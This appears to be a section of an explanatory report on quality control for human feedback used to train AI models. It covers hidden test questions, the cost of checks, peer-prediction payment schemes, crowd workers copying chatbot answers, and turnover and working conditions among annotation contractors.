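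Workers get training and written guidelines after the test and before the paid work. Guidelines can remove errors that voting can't, such as those that arise when half the pool thinks "better" means more polite and the other half thinks it means more accurate. But they can also create errors that the whole pool shares. If the guidelines emphasise thoroughness, everyone may start to favour long answers, and test questions written by the same author will count those choices as correct.

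### Hidden test questions and review

The developer checks trainers after hiring them by mixing questions with known answers into their ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend choosing questions that have a clear answer and look like all the others. They use a reward model to select the comparisons it scores with the most certainty, and suggest that experts then check the selection. They think a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred, are enough. With a much smaller set, trainers could learn to recognise the test questions and take care only on those.

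Liu and colleagues tried this with 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each person saw nine pairs of chatbot answers and judged which answer in each pair was safer. They earned a bonus worth half the base payment if they answered both hidden test questions correctly. The test questions looked like all the others for half of the people, while for the rest the same two questions included an instruction such as "please select Response 1".

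| Type of test question | Accuracy on other questions, passed | Accuracy on other questions, failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated the groups by 11 points and the instructions separated them by 7, but with so few people this difference could be due to chance. Two questions are also a weak test, since someone who clicks at random gets both right a quarter of the time. Everyone was offered a bonus, so the experiment gives no evidence that bonuses make people more careful.

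If one item in 20 is a hidden test, a trainer answers only 50 test questions in every 1,000 items, so someone who stops trying after the first week could go unnoticed for a long time. Putting more test questions in early work, or in the work of people whose speed has suddenly changed, shortens the delay.

Review by a second trainer is better for finding careless trainers than for correcting single answers. Two people who are each right 70% of the time disagree on 42% of pairs, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. If the developer keeps only the pairs on which they agree, 84% of the remaining labels are correct, but the two judgements together provide about 14% less information than if each person had judged a different pair.

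### What the checks add to the price

In the earlier cost formula, a non-expert's 15-minute comparison of two answers about drugs cost $10.41. That price included recruitment and some review, but no screening test, training or hidden questions. The table adds the cost of these three for a pool of 100 people. It assumes four hours of paid training, 20 hours of an expert's time to write the guidelines, and 50 physician judgements for the answer key.

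| Cost per judgement | 1,000 judgements per trainer | 100 judgements per trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer's pay | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Second review of one in ten | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Recruitment | $0.05 | $0.50 |
| Screening test | $0.40 | $3.97 |
| Training | $0.08 | $0.80 |
| Guidelines and answer key | $0.06 | $0.59 |
| Hidden test questions, one in 20 | $0.26 | $0.26 |
| Cost before rejections | $6.35 | $11.62 |
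| Price after rejections and the supplier's third | $11.91 | $21.79 |

High turnover can use up almost all the savings from cheap feedback. The two kinds of test take about 10% of the budget if trainers stay for 1,000 judgements and 36% if they leave after 100. The full set of checks raises the price by 14% in the first case and more than doubles it in the second. With that higher turnover, four non-expert judgements would cost $87, compared with $91.67 for one physician judgement, which carries about as much information.

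### Paying by the hour, by the item or by results

Hourly pay gives trainers no reason to rush or to concentrate, so companies that pay this way tend to set time limits or monitor trainers' screens. Payment per item rewards speed. If the 15-minute comparison pays $5, a careful person earns $20 an hour, and someone who clicks at random every 30 seconds earns $600. The random clicker would collect $5,000 before answering 50 hidden questions, so a developer who pays by the item should also check completion times and hold back payment until the checks are done.

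A bonus for passing the hidden tests rewards accuracy more directly. Liu and colleagues analysed this as a game where the company sets the pay and the trainer then decides how hard to work, an approach also taken in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025). If the trainer's effort were fixed, the chance of paying the wrong people would fall exponentially with the number of test questions. But when the test is accurate enough that careful trainers nearly always pass, they can work a little less and still pass, so their effort falls towards the level needed to pass. The remaining uncertainty about who gets the bonus therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

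### Paying for agreement without an answer key

Paying trainers for agreeing with one another when there is no answer key can reward laziness. Suppose that 90% of an agent's runs are safe and that careful trainers are right 80% of the time. Two careful trainers agree on 68% of runs. Someone who calls every run safe without looking agrees with a careful trainer on 74%, and so earns more.

Dasgupta and Ghosh designed a payment that removes this advantage. It is a form of *peer prediction*, a family of schemes that score people by comparing their answers with other people's. For each item, the program picks a second trainer who judged the same item and calculates:

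score = agreement − (f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g))

Agreement is 1 if the two gave the same answer and 0 if they didn't. The values f and g are the shares of their other items that each called safe. The part in brackets is how often they would agree by chance at those rates.

| What the trainer does | Agreement with a careful trainer | Agreement expected by chance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
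| Judges carefully, 80% right | 68% | 61.5% | 0.065 |
| Calls every run safe | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Calls a random 74% of runs safe | 61.5% | 61.5% | 0 |

The average score is 2(2p − 1)² × h(1 − h), where h is the share of runs that are safe and p is each trainer's accuracy. The paper leaves out the factor of 2, which makes no difference once the developer scales the payment. The score rises with (2p − 1)², which also measures how informative a judgement is.

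Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that if everyone else is careful and honest, nobody can earn more by behaving differently, and that no other stable pattern of behaviour pays better. Reversing every answer would pay equally well if everybody did it, but even a small chance that the second trainer is trustworthy rules this out, whether or not the developer knows which trainers are trustworthy.

The proof assumes that each item has a correct yes-or-no answer and that trainers who make an effort do better than chance. Each trainer must judge several items without knowing who the second trainer is, so that the two can't coordinate. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends the scheme to questions with more than two answers. Many other peer-prediction schemes also require everyone to start with the same expectations about which answers are likely. *Truthfulness Despite Weak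 Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train AI models, proves that this requirement is unnecessary if the pool is large and diverse enough. The related *Bayesian truth serum* also asks people to predict how others will answer, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that its guarantee requires very many people per item.

Luck is a serious practical problem. To pay a careful trainer $5 per run on average, the developer in the example would have to pay about $77 per point, so the trainer would gain about $30 from each agreement and lose $47 from each disagreement. Over 100 runs, a careful trainer would earn $500 on average but would end up owing money about one time in twelve. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, note that the usual guarantees concern average scores and assume that people value each extra point equally, which few people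 would if they relied on the income. They offer a scheme for yes-or-no questions in which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score. A developer could also keep ordinary wages and use the scores only to set a small bonus or decide whom to keep.

### Trainers who want to steer the model

A trainer who works hard may still answer dishonestly to influence the model. Suppose three trainers want answers of 100, 100 and 400 words, and the developer trains the model to write the average length, 200 words. If the third trainer claims to want 1,000 words, the average becomes 400, which is what that trainer wanted. The median would stay at 100 whatever the third trainer said, but an honest preference for longer answers would also have no effect.

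*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) formally defines training as strategyproof if no trainer can get a model they like better by reporting false preferences, whatever the other trainers report. A weaker version of the definition allows a small gain of at most ε. Hidden tests offer little protection against false reporting, because a trainer can answer the factual questions honestly and exaggerate only on matters of taste.

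Other trainers want to do damage. One contractor, who has trained models for several companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst one, but doubted that it mattered among hundreds of raters. That is probably right for one person in a large pool. But if trainers are normally right 70% of the time and 5% of them guessed instead, each judgement from the pool would lose about 10% of its value. If the same 5% deliberately gave wrong answers nine times out of ten, the loss would be 28%. Hidden tests catch such people easily unless they recognise the questions.

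### Chatbot answers and false identities

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) published the first well-known measurement of chatbot use by crowd workers, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid people on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts, recorded their keystrokes and ran the summaries through a classifier. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

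More recent estimates depend heavily on the platform used to recruit people. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small, so the true rate on Prolific could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 19%, but the tenfold gap between the platforms is too large to be due to chance. Everyone surveyed had an approval rate above 98% from earlier jobs, so screening by past approval barely worked on Mechanical Turk.

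Other measurements of AI use on Prolific are also low. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of participants said they used AI to write or select answers, although people may not admit to it. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) surveyed 2,500 workers and also matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their Prolific submissions, so it did not rely on self-reports alone. It found that AI-assisted submissions were rare and came mostly from a few people, but that the customers who paid for them routinely approved them.

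Most of these figures come from surveys and writing tasks. A person comparing two long answers may be more tempted to ask a chatbot, and a choice between A and B has no writing style to examine. Even with text, researchers mostly have to guess whether a worker used a chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed chatbot text, usually because of its style or because the worker finished unusually fast. Five of the 44 had used automatic detectors. Seventeen had rejected the submissions, and 13 had taken no action against the workers.

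Cox obtained the rules for people who review OpenAI's contractors. The rules forbid the use of AI detectors on the grounds that they are unreliable. Reviewers must instead judge the overall pattern of someone's work, and must not tell the person what made them suspicious. Withholding the reasons makes it harder for cheats to adapt, but also harder for an honest person to answer a false accusation. Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

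False identities are harder to measure. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants and none of those on Prolific had closely related internet addresses. These addresses could belong to one person with many accounts or to a group working together. If one person controls five accounts, that person's opinion counts five times in a majority vote.

Video checks can help keep out fully automated accounts. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites an experiment by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific participants but only 17% of AI agents passed the check. A real person using a chatbot in another window would also pass.

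### Why chatbot answers weaken a vote

Chatbot answers can make a pool's majority vote less accurate even if the chatbot is more accurate than the people it replaces. A majority vote of nine independent trainers who are each right 70% of the time is right 90% of the time. If four of them start copying from the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, the average voter becomes more accurate, but the majority vote is right only 83% of the time. When the chatbot is wrong, all four copied votes are wrong, and the other five trainers must all be right to outvote them.

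Trainers who copy from different chatbots can still make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same answer if they are more accurate overall. As chatbots improve, trainers who copy them will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be the same.

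Hidden test questions can fail to catch workers who use chatbots. Liu and colleagues' method uses questions that an AI model answers with high confidence, and a chatbot will probably get those right too. Some of the questions should be ones that careful people answer correctly and popular chatbots don't.

Paying for agreement is also vulnerable to trainers who copy the same chatbot, because they agree with each other far more often than chance. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to this problem. The developer asks a chatbot the same questions, groups them by its answer, and scores agreement between trainers within each group. A trainer who copied the chatbot gives the same answer to every question in a group, like someone who calls every run safe, and so scores about zero. Careful trainers score higher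 because they still agree with one another about where the chatbot was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on real crowd data after replacing some workers with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common answer. On comparisons of chatbot answers, the score ranked a real worker above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 68% for Dawid and Skene's method and 65% for plain agreement. The developer's answers also came from GPT-4, which makes the test easier than it would be in practice. When the developer and the cheats used different models, some of the copied answers' extra agreement often remained. The method also can't reliably catch someone who forms an opinion first and blends it with the chatbot's.

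### Closures, low pay and monitoring

Projects often end for reasons unrelated to the quality of the trainers' work. OpenAI had been winding down its work with Scale AI for months and relying more on suppliers such as Mercor, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). Daily Dot reports that contractors learned by email of an earlier round of cuts at Scale AI. Scale AI attributed the cuts to a "shift in business strategy" and said they were not a layoff because they affected only contractors on project-based work, who received severance pay.

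If an annotation supplier closes, a developer may lose both the trained annotators and the records of how reliable each one was. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported in November that one such supplier, Sama, was closing and selling its assets.

Workers who stay often can't tell when the next task will arrive. In Dzieza's interviews, carried by 凤凰网, Katya said managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and hundreds of people then raced to claim them before they ran out. Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed said that requirements rose while time limits got shorter and pay fell, and that new recruits replaced people who couldn't keep up. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists similar complaints among US data workers, including low wages, unpaid training and unclear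 evaluation standards.

Monitoring can distort the work it is meant to measure. Mercor's software tracked a trainer called Chris to the second, prompted him when he stopped typing for a few minutes, and could lead to deductions for time it classed as unproductive. He began switching it off while he read the instructions, to appear faster. A developer who relied on those records might then set an even shorter time limit. The company says it needs the software to record hours accurately and to stop people from using AI. But time pressure also makes AI more tempting. One contractor, who told Cox they had "just needed a little boost", lost their job for using it.

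Developers can also lose experienced raters in disputes over working conditions. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI workers were fired amid fight over working conditions* summarises a WIRED report on GlobalLogic, a contractor whose raters assess Google's AI. Two workers complained to the US labour board that they had lost their jobs unfairly, one after raising the subject of pay. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a system to replace them, which gives them little reason to do the work well. The reply quoted by Slashdot stressed that the workers are GlobalLogic's employees.

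These accounts rely mainly on interviews and complaints, and none compares the accuracy of data from well-treated and badly treated trainers. The effect of turnover on cost is easier to estimate. At the prices in the table above, a developer who kept trainers for 1,000 judgements instead of 100 could raise their pay from $20 to nearly $37 an hour without paying more per judgement. Higher pay would not help if the project closed after two days. A trainer who judged one pair every 15 minutes would have completed about 64 by then, too few to cover the cost of the screening test.
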